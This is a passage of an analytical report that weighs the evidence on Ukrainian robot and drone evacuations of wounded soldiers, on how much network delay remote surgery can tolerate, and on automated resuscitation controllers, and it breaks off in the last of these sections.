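Six attempts to rescue Maksym, a wounded Ukrainian soldier, failed. Euromaidan Press' *Trapped for 33 days in occupied zone, wounded Ukrainian soldier rescued* reports the battalion's account that each attempt used a ground robot and that all six robots, four of them from neighbouring units, were destroyed or disabled. In a CNN interview reposted by Digitpatrox as *He was trapped on the front line for a month*, Maksym said one robot reached him before the Russians blew it up.

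The seventh robot was a MAUL. It drove over an anti-personnel mine on the way in and carried on with a damaged wheel. Maksym climbed into the capsule himself. He remembers that the robot could no longer turn left, and that he was soaking wet and expected it to get stuck or be hit by a drone, and that he would then die. On the way back a Russian drone dropped a munition. The whole trip covered 64 kilometres, 37 of them on the damaged wheel, and took 5 hours and 58 minutes.

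The accounts agree on this outline but differ on several details:

- **Distance behind the lines.** Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* puts Maksym 64 kilometres inside Russian-held territory. That is the length of the whole route, there and back. If the two legs were about equal, he was some 32 kilometres from the starting point, and part of that was probably Ukrainian-held ground. Soldier's figure of about 30 kilometres behind Russian lines is therefore likely to be too high as well.
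- **The mine.** Soldier has the robot losing a wheel halfway to him. The Ukrainian accounts describe a damaged wheel, and their distances put the explosion about 27 kilometres into the trip, or roughly five kilometres short of him.
- **Speed.** The battalion gives an average of 13 kilometres an hour, but 64 kilometres in just under six hours is less than 11. The higher figure presumably leaves out about an hour of standing still.
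- **The munition.** President of Ukraine's *President Awarded State Honors to the Servicemen* (2025) describes a hit on the robot that the passenger survived thanks to the armour. Maksym heard explosions and smelled gunpowder, but people told him afterwards that the munition had landed nearby. He does not know for sure.

The last difference matters most, because a near miss is much weaker evidence that the capsule works. A later mission provides better evidence. Militarnyi's *UGV Armored Pod Rescued Wounded Soldier During Evacuation at Frontline* reports that an FPV drone hit and disabled a robot carrying a wounded soldier about four kilometres into its return journey. Soldiers from a neighbouring unit took him out, and he had no new injuries. The armour protected him, but the rescue still depended on people close enough to reach him.

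President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Maksym's life had been saved, which seems fair, since nothing else had worked. Maksym still lost his leg. His foot was already shattered, so an earlier rescue might not have saved the leg, but a month under a tourniquet left surgeons little they could save.

In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) accepts that losing six robots for one man looks disastrous if one only counts losses, but argues that the operation was justified compared with sending rescue teams repeatedly over the same ground. The figures support this argument. Six crews of four would have put 24 people on that road, while the six robots probably cost between $30,000 and $120,000, or a little more, based on CNN's prices of $5,000 to more than $20,000 for Ukrainian land drones.

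Maksym's rescue is easily confused with one from January 2026. *Ground robot helps evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldier on 11th attempt* (Levytska, 2026) describes a soldier of the 53rd Mechanized Brigade who had a gunshot wound and was effectively behind enemy positions. His brigade failed eight times to evacuate him, and the medical battalion then lost two robots before it got him out. The reported route and duration are the same as in Maksym's rescue, 64 kilometres and 5 hours 58 minutes, although the speeds differ. The match could be a coincidence, but somebody may have copied the figures from the earlier announcement.

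### Private "Spartak"

The battalion's rescue of a soldier it calls "Spartak" in March 2026 involved much more remote medical help. A Russian reconnaissance drone spotted him while he was preparing positions, so he moved, and on the way he set off a mine. He had shrapnel wounds in both legs and could not walk. ArmyInform's *Rescue of Private "Spartak"* describes how a remote medical adviser guided his comrades through urgent care, including packing the wounds (pressing dressing deep into them to stop the bleeding).

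The robot set out only after this. The ground was so densely mined that the team had to do extra reconnaissance and drive slowly, and the mission took 5 hours and 15 minutes. FPV drones attacked along the way. Someone kept talking to Spartak through the capsule's audio system until an evacuation team collected him and took him to surgeons.

The robot may have contributed the least to Spartak's medical care during this rescue. He had shrapnel wounds in both legs and could have bled to death long before it arrived, but his comrades and whoever was advising them prevented that. Advice over a radio would have helped him much less if he had been alone.

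Some missions are slower still. Bidochko describes one near Pokrovsk, also in March 2026, in which a Bizon robot took 12 hours to make a round trip of about 24 kilometres. It averaged about two kilometres an hour, well below walking pace. An FPV drone hit the robot, and it lost contact for a while, but the casualty survived. Evacuations this slow suit people who are already stable or have no other choice.

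### What the totals count

Ukraine's Defence Ministry publishes monthly totals for ground robot missions, which appear in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The Third Army Corps, one of the heaviest users, gave figures at a press conference, which Kohanets reported in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers*. Other numbers come from single units or from the mission log that the armed forces introduced in Delta.

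| Who counted | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Ministry | January 2026 | 7,511 missions of all kinds |
| Defence Ministry | August 2026 | 25,143 missions of all kinds |
| Defence Ministry | January to August 2026 | 111,377 missions of all kinds |
| Third Army Corps | Year to June 2026 | Over 18,000 missions, over 600 wounded evacuated |
| Delta log | By 12 January 2026 | About 60 verified evacuation missions |
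| First Separate Medical Battalion | One day, reported 7 April 2026 | Six successful evacuations with two UGVs |

The ministry's totals combine evacuation with supply runs, mine clearance and combat. The reported breakdown also varies by source. Bidochko reports that supply and evacuation make up about 95% of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, while an army officer quoted in The Strategist put them at 47% of UGV missions overall.

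A single trip can also involve both delivery and evacuation. Militarnyi's *Ground Robotic System of Ukraine’s 13th Khartiia Brigade Saves Wounded Infantryman* describes how the operators of a cargo robot heard during a delivery run about a man nearby with a serious leg wound. They redirected the robot, and it took him to an evacuation point more than 13 kilometres away.

The corps' figures work out to one wounded soldier evacuated for every 30 missions. If the rest of the army had the same ratio, August's missions would have evacuated about 840 people. That would be around 5% to 7% of the month's wounded, based on the average of 400 to 600 a day cited earlier. This estimate builds one guess on another, and the share varies enormously between units. The 3rd Assault Brigade, for example, reports that robots now do all its battlefield evacuations.

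### Why there is no success rate

In Maksym's case, the robots' success rate was one in seven by attempts and one in one by casualties. Both rates are correct, and a ministry, a manufacturer and a sceptic would probably not all choose the same one. A useful rate would also have to account for people who died while waiting for the next attempt, who are missing from both.

Failed evacuations seldom become public unless a success follows. Militarnyi's *After 275 Days on Position, Soldier Evacuated from Vovchansk by Ground Drone* (2025) reports that the 57th Brigade needed four attempts to get a nearly immobile soldier out of Vovchansk in December 2025. On the last attempt, the robot got stuck in a crater until soldiers pushed it out. This rescue, Maksym's and the one in January were all celebrated, but they followed a total of 19 failed attempts that nobody would have heard about if the units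 had given up. These were unusually hard cases, so the ratio of failures to successes is a poor guide to ordinary evacuations.

Ukraine's "e-points" system also gives units a reason to record successful evacuations, but no obvious reason to record the ones that went wrong. Units earn these credits for destroying Russian equipment and personnel. In late 2025 they earned none for evacuating the wounded, but by January 2026 a unit could earn 70 to 120 points for each wounded soldier it brought out. The Delta log could answer many of these questions if it included every attempt, with the distance, the injury and the result.

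The few available failure rates differ widely. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told The Strategist that his unit had lost two UGVs in its last 60 missions, one to an FPV drone and one to operator error. A Ukrainian officer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* put the failure rate at four out of five in some conditions, because of drones and rough ground. Both could be right about their own sectors, but neither rate applies to the whole front. If each attempt has an 80% chance of failing, six failures in a row should happen about a quarter of the time. At a loss rate of 2 in 60, six losses in a row would be close to impossible, so Maksym was clearly somewhere much worse than the average route.

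There is no comparison group either. To learn whether robots improve survival, researchers would have to compare casualties evacuated by robot, crewed vehicle and stretcher who had similar wounds and faced similar distances and drone activity. They would also have to count the rescuers who died. Robots currently look worse than they are because commanders send them to places that are too dangerous for anyone else. They also look better than they are because their passengers have already lived long enough to be collected, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

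### Lives saved, or a last resort?

Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting personnel casualties by up to 30%, according to Military Times (2026). Some reduction is very plausible, because soldiers avoid the danger of driving ammunition to the front when robots do it. However, the figure covers every kind of robot work, and "up to" could refer to the best single unit. The figure also mainly concerns people who were never wounded, so it is little evidence of how the wounded fare on a robot.

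The people who run the missions tend to be more cautious. Mathematician, the call sign of the man who heads the Khartiia Brigade's UGV department, told Militarnyi that evacuation by robot was "a last resort" for when there was no safer way to collect someone. His brigade is one of the most experienced with these machines, but he did not yet consider them highly reliable and said everyone was extremely tense on each mission.

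In August 2026, Maksym Shtrul, who commands a company in the medical battalion, recalled that one of the first major operations of this kind had used around four robots to bring out a single soldier. On one mission, artillery and about 15 FPV drones attacked a robot as it crossed open ground. Shtrul thought the Russians were trying to hit anything that moved rather than systematically hunting evacuation robots. He added that a glide bomb can leave a crater five metres deep in a road that was clear when the team planned the route, and that a UGV cannot cross a river.

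In another case that month, an FPV drone disabled a robot sent as a last resort to fetch two seriously wounded men from the 475th Assault Regiment, who were waiting in the open in the Kharkiv region. While the command post was looking for another way to reach them, a civilian pickup truck appeared on the surveillance video. Hromadske's *Ukrainian commander rescues two wounded soldiers after drone disables their evacuation robot* (2026) reports that the driver was their company commander, Vladyslav Polskyi, who loaded both men and drove them out. He received the title of Hero of Ukraine, which is surely why the robot's failure became public. The rescue doesn't show that pickups are safer than robots, because another drone attack a few minutes later could have killed all three men.

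Crewed vehicles are still needed further from the front. A Ukrainian company that builds both robots and armoured vehicles told Mukhina (2026), in *Robots won’t replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*, that the two complement each other. The company has an interest in selling both, but the November mission supports its claim, since each run ended at an armoured vehicle with medics. Ukraine has an 80% shortage of armoured vehicles for medical evacuation, so there could be none waiting when a robot brings a casualty out of the most dangerous area.

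The officials and the commanders disagree less than it seems. Robots can be a last resort and still save many lives where the threat from drones rules out every other way of evacuating the wounded, as it now does along much of the front. The strongest argument for robots is that no crew dies when one is destroyed on its way to a casualty, which is true whatever their success rate. The case is weaker for the casualty. He is better off with a robot than with no rescue, but the published evidence is not enough to tell whether he is better off than with a crew willing to take the risk.

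### A soldier under a hexacopter

On 19 October 2026 the 92nd Assault Brigade announced what it called the world's first evacuation of a wounded soldier from the front line by aerial drone. Earlier trials elsewhere had flown mannequins. An Ayudag-6, a heavy six-rotor bomber drone from the Ukrainian company Gurzuf Defence, carried the soldier, an infantryman in the 30th Mechanized Brigade.

The brigade had ruled out a ground robot because of mines and Russian FPV drones. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's 92nd Brigade Reports 62-Kilometer Drone Rescue of Wounded Soldier* (2026) dates the flight to 4 October and places it in the Kupiansk sector. The soldier fastened himself beneath the aircraft, and a drone operator from his own brigade flew it. According to Gurzuf, the flight covered 62 kilometres in just under an hour and a quarter, or about 50 kilometres an hour. It isn't clear whether this includes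 the empty trip out. If so, the soldier would have been in the air for roughly half that time. Troops met him on landing and arranged his transfer to hospital.

Keeping the load steady was the main engineering problem. The drone weighed 98 kilograms and carried a 130-kilogram load using a special sling and winch, according to *Ukrainian hexacopter drone executes world-first aerial medevac* (Szondy, 2026). A person hanging under a lighter aircraft swings like a pendulum. When the drone brakes, he keeps moving forward and pulls it with him, and a clumsy correction can make the next swing bigger. Soldiers and the manufacturer developed a modification to keep the drone from tipping over or swinging too much, and tested it on Gurzuf's ranges before the flight, according to the Ukrainian news digest h.ua (*ЗСУ вперше у світі евакуювали пораненого бійця з передової гексакоптером*, 2026). Neither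 the brigade nor Gurzuf has publicly explained how the modification works.

The digest also gives the Ayudag-6's normal limits as 90 kilograms and 25 kilometres. The rescue exceeded the weight limit by almost half, and it exceeded the distance limit even if the 62 kilometres was a round trip. The modification may have raised the limits, or the published figures may be conservative. Otherwise, the drone flew with very little margin.

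The flight shows that a cargo drone can bring a living person out of a place that ground robots cannot reach. One success is very little evidence about the risk, because a method that killed half its passengers would still have an even chance of succeeding on its first flight, and the brigade announced this flight only after it had gone well. The passenger was also a favourable case. He was fit enough to strap himself in, and he had already survived for months, since EconoTimes had earlier reported that he was wounded in February. Somebody unconscious or bleeding heavily would need a comrade to fasten the sling. Gurzuf itself considers flying a wounded person very risky and recommends it only when no other rescue is possible.

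## How much delay can a remote surgeon work with?

The driver of a MAUL robot copes with a quarter-second delay by steering according to where the vehicle is about to be, but a surgeon cutting near an artery has only a few millimetres to spare. Armies are still interested in remote surgery because most of the potentially survivable deaths in the US combat data came from bleeding that a first aid kit cannot stop, and because projects such as Trauma Pod relied on a distant surgeon to make every cut.

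Researchers have put the acceptable delay anywhere from 100 to more than 300 milliseconds (ms). The most recent international guidance, *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026), recommends a total delay below 300 ms and ideally below 200 ms. That limit is reasonable for a planned operation over a steady connection, but nobody has established one for a casualty who is bleeding heavily.

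### Where the milliseconds go

In telesurgery, a long-distance network connects the surgeon's console to the robot beside the patient. The console sends each of the surgeon's movements to the robot, the robot's motors carry it out, and a camera films the result. A computer compresses the video, the network carries it back, and another computer decompresses it for the surgeon's screen. Latency is the total time these steps take.

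The network often accounts for the smaller part of the total delay. In a Chinese clinical trial, *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, the network round trip averaged 38 ms, while video coding took 20 ms and the display another 21 ms, not counting the robot's own delay. A Japanese field experiment, *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan*, connected hospitals 150 kilometres apart. The network delay was 4 or 10 ms depending on the type of line, but the picture took 92 to 95 ms to get from the camera to the screen, so a faster line would hardly have helped. Published figures are hard to compare because some teams report only the network delay and others report the total.

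Distance matters much more by satellite. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at an altitude of 35,786 kilometres. The surgeon's command has to go up and come down, and so does the returning image, which makes four passes at the speed of light:

4 × 35,786 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.477 seconds

Engineering cannot reduce those 477 ms, and the robot, the video coding and the ground network add to them. In *Effects of latency on telesurgery*, Rayman, Primak and colleagues used a satellite link with a delay of about 600 ms. Starlink satellites orbit at about 550 kilometres, so the same four passes take at least 7 ms, but the rest of the route makes the delay much longer in practice. In *A New Technological Approach to Robotic Telesurgery with Starlink*, Ueda, Kanno and Sato (2025) removed part of a pig's lung from 1,000 kilometres away, with an average communication delay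 of about 130 ms.

### What a delay does to the hand

With a total latency of 78 ms, an instrument moving at 20 millimetres a second travels about 1.6 millimetres before the surgeon sees it start to move. At 378 ms it travels 7.6 millimetres, a little more than the normal width of the main bile duct. To keep this unseen travel below one millimetre, the surgeon could move the instrument at nearly 13 millimetres a second with the shorter delay, but at less than 3 with the longer one.

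Surgeons slow down near anything delicate, but delay also misleads them about how far the instrument has moved. *Technical evaluation of robotic tele-cholecystectomy* (Ebihara, Hirano and colleagues, 2023) describes how a surgeon who sees the instrument lagging thinks they haven't moved it far enough and pushes further. The instrument overshoots, the surgeon sees this late and pulls back, and the correction can overshoot too. With a longer delay, the instrument swings back and forth around its target.

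In one experiment, eight expert surgeons removed a model gallbladder both locally and from 250 kilometres away. The remote and local operations took almost the same time, but the left-hand instrument travelled a median of 8.7 metres in the remote operations and 5.9 metres in the local ones. The average communication delay was only 8 ms, which seems too short to explain the difference, so the full delay from camera to screen was probably much longer. The difference might also be due to chance, because it was the only one of several comparisons to reach statistical significance.

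Surgeons may not notice a delay that affects them. In simulator tests funded by the US Defense Department, they did not detect lags of 30 to 150 ms, but they noticed lags above 300 ms and lost confidence at 600 ms, according to Healthcare Dive.

### When the delay keeps changing

Networks send data in small packets. Jitter is variation in how long the packets take to arrive, and packet loss means that some never do. A surgeon can get used to a constant delay, because each hand movement produces its result after the same wait. If the delay keeps changing, the surgeon cannot learn what to expect, and cannot tell whether an instrument has stopped because it has reached its target or because the rest of the movement is still on its way.

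Engineers can remove jitter by adding latency. If packets take between 100 and 250 ms to arrive, the receiving computer can hold the early ones so that every packet is delayed by 250 ms. This fails when a packet takes longer than 250 ms.

Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh (2026) tested several kinds of bad connection in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service*. Fifteen engineering students each completed 12 trials on a surgical simulator. In each trial they picked up six pegs one at a time, passed each from one gripper to the other in mid-air, and set it down on a new pole. The software delayed or dropped their commands in random patterns based on real mobile networks. The table gives the results for roughly 90 pegs in each condition, with errors such as drops, collisions and repeated attempts added together.

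| Connection | Seconds per peg | Errors | Pegs successfully moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22 | 11 to 18 | 99–100% |
| Average delay 100 ms | 27 | 20 | 96% |
| Average delay 300 ms | 34 | 47 | 92% |
| Average delay 500 ms | 48 | 75 | 92% |
| Half of packets lost | 36 | 34 | 96% |
| Outages of up to 1 second, 30% of the time | 47 | 67 | 96% |
| Outages of up to 2 seconds, 50% of the time | 64 | 37 | 98% |

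In the last two rows, the connection with short outages worked for more of the time, yet the students made nearly twice as many errors on it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unpredictability, since the short outages made movements hard to plan, whereas people tend to be more careful on a connection that is plainly bad. During outages the students also made small movements to check whether the link had come back, which is harmless with a plastic peg but could injure a patient if the robot is holding a blade inside the abdomen.

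Still, long delays produced the most errors, so length matters as well as unpredictability. The experiment did not compare a constant delay with a variable one of the same average length. It also did not alter the video and used students moving rigid objects, so its results do not apply directly to surgeons working on soft tissue.

An average delay can hide brief interruptions, as the Starlink operation shows. The delay averaged 130 ms, but the picture or the controls also faltered for a few seconds about once every five minutes, possibly as the link switched between satellites. Over an operation of 2 hours and 44 minutes, that would have been roughly 30 times. The surgeon finished without obvious damage to the pig's organs, but a few seconds without control could be very serious if a vessel has just torn. In *Remote telesurgery in humans*, Barba, Stramiello and colleagues (2022) criticize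 published studies of remote surgery on humans up to 2020 for giving at most a single figure for latency and never mentioning how much it varied.

### From New York to the sea floor

In the best-known early remote operation, in September 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg. The operation took 54 minutes over a dedicated fibre-optic line, with a delay of 155 ms. A Canadian service then carried out dozens of operations between hospitals 400 kilometres apart, with delays of 135 to 150 ms. Its lead surgeon reported that above 200 ms he had to slow down to avoid overshooting.

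A University of Washington team tested its RAVEN surgical robot on NEEMO 12, a NASA mission in an undersea habitat, and in the high desert, where an unmanned aircraft relayed the signal. In training tasks with simulated delays of 0, 250 and 500 ms, operators made more errors as the delay grew. In a trial involving Walter Reed Army Medical Center, surgeons in Colorado and Ohio tried to remove pigs' kidneys in California over the public internet. CancerNetwork's *Surgeons Perform Remote Robotic Animal Nephrectomy Over Public Internet* reports that with a 900 ms delay and a poor picture, they could only assist the surgeons on site. They later got better video equipment.

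### Why the proposed limits differ

The most systematic evidence on long delays comes from *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance* (2014). Sixteen medical students practiced dissection and needle driving on a simulator with delays from 0 to 1,000 ms. The delays came in random order, and the students weren't told their length. Task times and errors rose at an increasing rate as the delay grew. The researchers rated delays up to 200 ms as ideal, 300 ms as suitable, and 400 to 500 ms as possibly acceptable but tiring. They would accept 600 to 700 ms only for simple, low-risk procedures. In *The impact of latency on surgical precision and task completion*, five surgeons finished every task at 500 ms, but they made more errors and took longer, so finishing the tasks isn't enough to show that this delay is acceptable for surgery.

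Those targets stayed still, but a living patient's body moves with each breath. *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues, 2022) tested tasks on a platform that imitated this movement, shifting one centimetre from side to side 12 times a minute. Thirty-four people worked with delays from 0 to 300 ms. In the hardest task, passing rings from one hand to the other, the typical time rose from 41 seconds with no delay to 47 at 70 ms, 51 at 100 ms and 59 at 150 ms. Faults rose steeply between 200 and 300 ms.

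The team set its limit at 100 ms, mainly because task times rose significantly between 100 and 150 ms but not between 70 and 100 ms. This is a weak basis for a safety limit, because performance had already worsened significantly between 0 and 70 ms, and slower work is not necessarily dangerous. The participants also knew the delays and always faced them in order from shortest to longest. Practice should have helped them most at the long delays, so the experiment may well understate the harm.

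Nankaku and colleagues also found that surgeons with robotic experience, working with a 100 ms delay, took about as long as students and junior doctors with no delay. At 150 ms, they were clearly slower than young surgeons who had no delay but had never operated with a robot. A remote expert may therefore be no better than an ordinary surgeon on site. But the study included only five experts, and a casualty near the front may have no surgeon on site.

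Operations on live animals have led to higher limits. The team behind the 2001 transatlantic operation put the limit at 330 ms after removing gallbladders remotely from six pigs and one patient, according to Nankaku and colleagues, although the delay in those operations averaged only 155 ms. *Influence of network latency and bandwidth on robot-assisted laparoscopic telesurgery* (2025), by Wang, Ai and colleagues at the Chinese army's main hospital, describes 108 operations on pigs in Sanya by surgeons in Beijing, 3,000 kilometres away. The surgeons completed all of them, and the team concluded that 320 ms was acceptable, but 93 of the operations ran under the system's natural conditions, with a total delay of about 170 ms. At 320 ms, six experienced surgeons finished the set tasks, which included removing part of a kidney, but reported significantly more effort and time pressure. The team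 chose 320 ms as a cautious limit because it thought safety was already falling, and it did not test longer delays to find the point at which surgeons would fail.

Wang and colleagues also cut a kidney vein or a pelvic artery and had a different surgeon, who did not know where the injury was, stop the bleeding. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a combat wound. The surgeons stopped every bleed, but the team varied the bandwidth (how much data the link can carry) and did not add any delay. The results are therefore good evidence for surgery with a blurred picture at about 170 ms, but very little evidence about stopping a bleed at 320 ms.

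The best evidence from patients comes from surgery with short network delays. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, randomly assigned 72 people with kidney tumours or prostate cancer to remote or local robotic surgery. Remote surgery was no less successful than local surgery, within a margin of ten percentage points. The average round-trip network delay was between 20 and 48 ms. Every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations, and the patients were stable and well prepared.

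### The cadaver study for combat care

*Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care* (Bartlett, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) makes the most optimistic claim for military use. The team's goal was surgery aboard ships. Project leader Stephen Bartlett told his university, UIC in Chicago, that the team wanted to prepare for casualties in the South China Sea, where only satellites can provide the connection. The US Navy's research office is funding the work with $9 million.

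The team connected the university to a military medical school in Bethesda, Maryland, 1,096 kilometres away, by fibre-optic cable. Surgeons at each end operated on cadavers at the other with a modified MIRA, a surgical robot made by Virtual Incision. The robot's delay was 50 ms and the network's was 28 ms. The researchers added between 0 and 300 ms to imitate a satellite link, for a total of 78 to 378 ms. Four surgeons carried out 26 procedures: 12 gallbladder removals and 14 dissections of the right side of the colon, without rejoining the bowel. A senior surgeon rated each performance, and the operating surgeons rated their own workload.

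Ratings stayed between 4 and 5 out of 5. They did not correlate with delay (p = 0.41), and neither did workload (p = 0.47) or the time to remove a gallbladder (p = 0.47). Colon dissections got faster as the delay increased (p = 0.005). One bile duct was injured, which Bartlett and colleagues attribute to a poorly preserved cadaver rather than surgical error. They conclude that surgeons tolerate much more latency than earlier work suggested, and that telesurgery for combat casualties is "highly feasible".

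The lack of a correlation in 26 procedures does not show that delay is harmless. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant, so delay could account for up to 15% of the variation in the ratings without the analysis detecting it. The uncertainty is larger still because four surgeons did all the procedures, and procedures by the same surgeon tend to be similar. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, which left little room for differences to show.

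A longer delay is very unlikely to have made the colon dissections faster. The most likely explanation is practice, if the surgeons tended to face the longer delays later, once they knew the robot and the procedure better. Their improvement could then have hidden any slowing caused by the delay. The journal version, *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care* (Merchant, Bianco and colleagues), emphasises how quickly each surgeon adapted. That is encouraging, since training could help other surgeons adapt too. But these surgeons adapted to an exceptionally steady connection, with jitter of 0.03 ms and no lost packets, and a satellite link in a war would be less steady.

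Six of the 17 authors worked for companies with a stake in the result, three for Virtual Incision and three for Sovato, which provided the connection. That is a reason to want an independent team to repeat the measurements before relying on such a confident conclusion, though it does not make the measurements wrong. Bartlett and several of the same colleagues also helped write the consensus limit of 300 ms, so it is not fully independent, though a jury of ten people from outside the field approved the text.

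The biggest gap is that cadavers do not bleed, as the team acknowledges. In a living patient, an overshoot of a few millimetres can tear a vessel, and the surgeon then has to find the tear quickly, beneath the blood and through the same delay. Cadavers do not breathe either, and the Japanese experiment suggests that movement makes delay harder to handle. Gallbladder and colon dissections are also orderly, unlike the search for a bleeding point in an abdomen full of blood and shrapnel.

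Bartlett told UIC that the often-quoted limit of 150 ms was "just conjecture" and that nobody had done real experiments on tolerable latency. He was wrong about the experiments, since several of those described above are years older than his. His case against treating 150 ms as a fixed limit is stronger. His team expects a low-orbit satellite to add about 100 ms, for a total near 180 ms, well inside the range it tested. A geostationary link would add at least 477 ms to the robot's 50 ms, putting the total outside that range.

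### Ways to work with a delay, and what they cost

**Motion scaling** shrinks the surgeon's movements. Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery*, a US Army-funded study, write the rule as:

x_f(t + d) = x_f(t + d − 1) + s × [x_l(t) − x_l(t − 1)]

Here x_l is the position of the surgeon's hand, x_f the position of the instrument, d the delay and s the scaling factor. At each step the instrument moves s times as far as the hand. If the hand moves at 50 millimetres a second and s is 0.4, the instrument moves at 20 millimetres a second. Reducing s to 0.2 halves the instrument's speed. With a delay of 378 ms, the distance it travels before the surgeon sees the movement then falls from 7.6 to 3.8 millimetres.

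In the first experiment, ten people without telesurgery experience used a computer mouse to hit targets on a screen with delays of up to 750 ms. Scaling factors of 0.4 and below reduced errors whenever there was a delay. The smallest factors also slowed people down, except at the longest delay, where they were already losing so much time to overshooting. In a second experiment, people moved pegs with a real surgical robot, and smaller factors again made them slower but gentler.

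The best scaling factor varied from person to person, and it was higher when the researchers gave more weight to speed. That is a problem for trauma surgery, because a bleeding patient needs a surgeon who is both fast and gentle. At small factors, surgeons also run out of room to move their hands and have to keep disconnecting the controls to reposition them.

**Move-and-wait** needs no equipment. The operator makes a small movement, stops until the picture catches up, and then makes the next one. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* (Korte, Nair and colleagues, 2014) found that people guiding a robot arm along a path adopted this strategy when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. They stayed accurate but took longer. When they were forced to keep pace, their accuracy fell substantially and some could not finish in time. If a repair takes 200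 separate movements, waiting 600 ms after each adds two minutes, during which the patient may keep bleeding.

**Predictive display** shows the surgeon where the instrument should be now, for instance by drawing a ghost image over the delayed video. A computer can predict the robot arm's movement well because it has the commands already on their way to the arm. It is much worse at predicting how a torn liver will stretch or where blood will collect, so a surgeon who trusts the predicted image may act on something that has not happened.

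**Local automation** gives part of the task to the machine. The surgeon might mark where a stitch should go, and the robot would place it using its own sensors, without network delay. The surgeon gives up some control, because with a half-second delay they cannot stop a bad movement as it begins. Lim and colleagues consider both predictive display and this kind of supervised automation unsuitable for surgery because they depend on accurate models of surroundings that change unpredictably. That conclusion may be too sweeping for short, repetitive steps, but fresh wounds do change unpredictably.

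**Lower picture quality** can keep the delay from growing when the link is congested. In the Chinese experiments on pigs, surgeons could still operate at 1 to 5 megabits a second, although stopping bleeding from a vein took more time and effort. Blood from the vein pooled over the injury, whereas blood spurting from an artery showed where the injury was. At 0.7 megabits a second, the surgeons struggled to recognise the tissue, and the team could not run the tests.

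### Who has to be beside the patient

None of these methods helps if the link fails completely. Telesurgical robots typically stop when they lose contact, which prevents uncontrolled movements but may leave an instrument holding a vessel in an open wound. Somebody then has to remove the robot and finish the operation, or at least stop the bleeding.

Fong and colleagues require a local surgeon who can either perform the procedure or control a haemorrhage. This surgeon must be in the room during the critical parts of high-risk operations, which they define as those with more than a 1.5% risk of major bleeding that requires a transfusion. For other operations, the surgeon need only be on site and available. The team beside the patient also includes an anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist, a scrub nurse or technician, and a circulating nurse. The team needs instruments for open surgery and, for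 high-risk operations, matched blood. It must rehearse removing the robot in an emergency and agree beforehand who decides in each kind of crisis.

The successful trials took much the same approach. In the randomised Chinese trial, a local surgeon could take over from a second console in the patient's operating room. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports operations between Shanghai and Kuwait with an average delay of 164 ms, during which a local surgeon was also ready but never had to step in.

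The guidance also recommends a network that works 99.999% of the time, which allows about a tenth of a second of failure in a three-hour operation. If the interruptions in the Starlink trial lasted three seconds each, that link was disturbed about 1% of the time, a thousand times the recommended limit.

Almost any casualty with bleeding in the trunk would count as high risk, so by civilian standards a remote surgeon could operate only with another surgeon in the room. Telesurgery would then bring specialist skill to a ship or field hospital, but it would not make surgery possible where there is no surgeon. An army might accept a lower standard when the only alternative is no operation, by the same reasoning that NATO's research group applied to drone flights. Even then, the patient would need someone on site who can manage anaesthesia and breathing, free the instruments and pack the wound.

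With fewer people or a worse link, the surgeon can still advise someone on site. The 2014 simulator study recommends doing this instead of operating remotely once the delay reaches 800 to 1,000 ms. Private Spartak's comrades packed his wounds on a remote adviser's instructions, and a one-second delay would have made little difference.

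## What treatment can a machine give when no medic is aboard?

A surgeon with a poor connection can still advise someone beside the patient, but when a casualty is alone in a moving vehicle, the surgeon can advise only the casualty. Machines can monitor a casualty who is alone, and in experiments they have adjusted fluids and drugs well enough to bring pigs out of life-threatening shock. There is much less evidence that machines can work out why a wounded person is getting worse or safely perform procedures that puncture or cut the body. In the main animal experiments, trained people inserted the lines and sensors before the machine took over.

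### How far each treatment commits the patient

Some mistakes are much easier to undo than others. A wrong monitor reading does no harm until somebody acts on it. Wrong advice is a little riskier, but the person receiving it may notice that it makes no sense. A conscious casualty alone in a vehicle might follow advice to tighten his own tourniquet or press on a dressing, but someone who has lost two litres of blood probably can't do either.

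A machine that controls a dose can also reduce it, but some treatments are easier to reverse than others. Extra oxygen leaves the body within minutes, and most of the effect of norepinephrine, a drug that tightens blood vessels, fades as quickly. A litre of fluid is harder to remove, and too much can strain the heart and flood the lungs. The US Air Force has begun with oxygen, one of the milder treatments. *Autonomous/Closed Loop Control for Combat Casualty Care* (Londergan, 2024) describes a clinical trial of automated oxygen control for patients on ventilators.

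A puncture or cut remains after the machine is switched off. A needle through the chest wall can save someone with a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung in which trapped air presses on the heart, but it can also collapse a healthy lung. Injections are hard to reverse too, because nobody can remove a full dose from a muscle.

### One cycle of a resuscitation controller

The US Army Institute of Surgical Research has built an adaptive resuscitation controller (ARC), which runs a pump until the patient's blood pressure reaches a target. ARC measures how strongly each patient responds to fluid and calculates the next dose from that, whereas ReFit, the program in the earlier pig experiments, selects from fixed dose steps.

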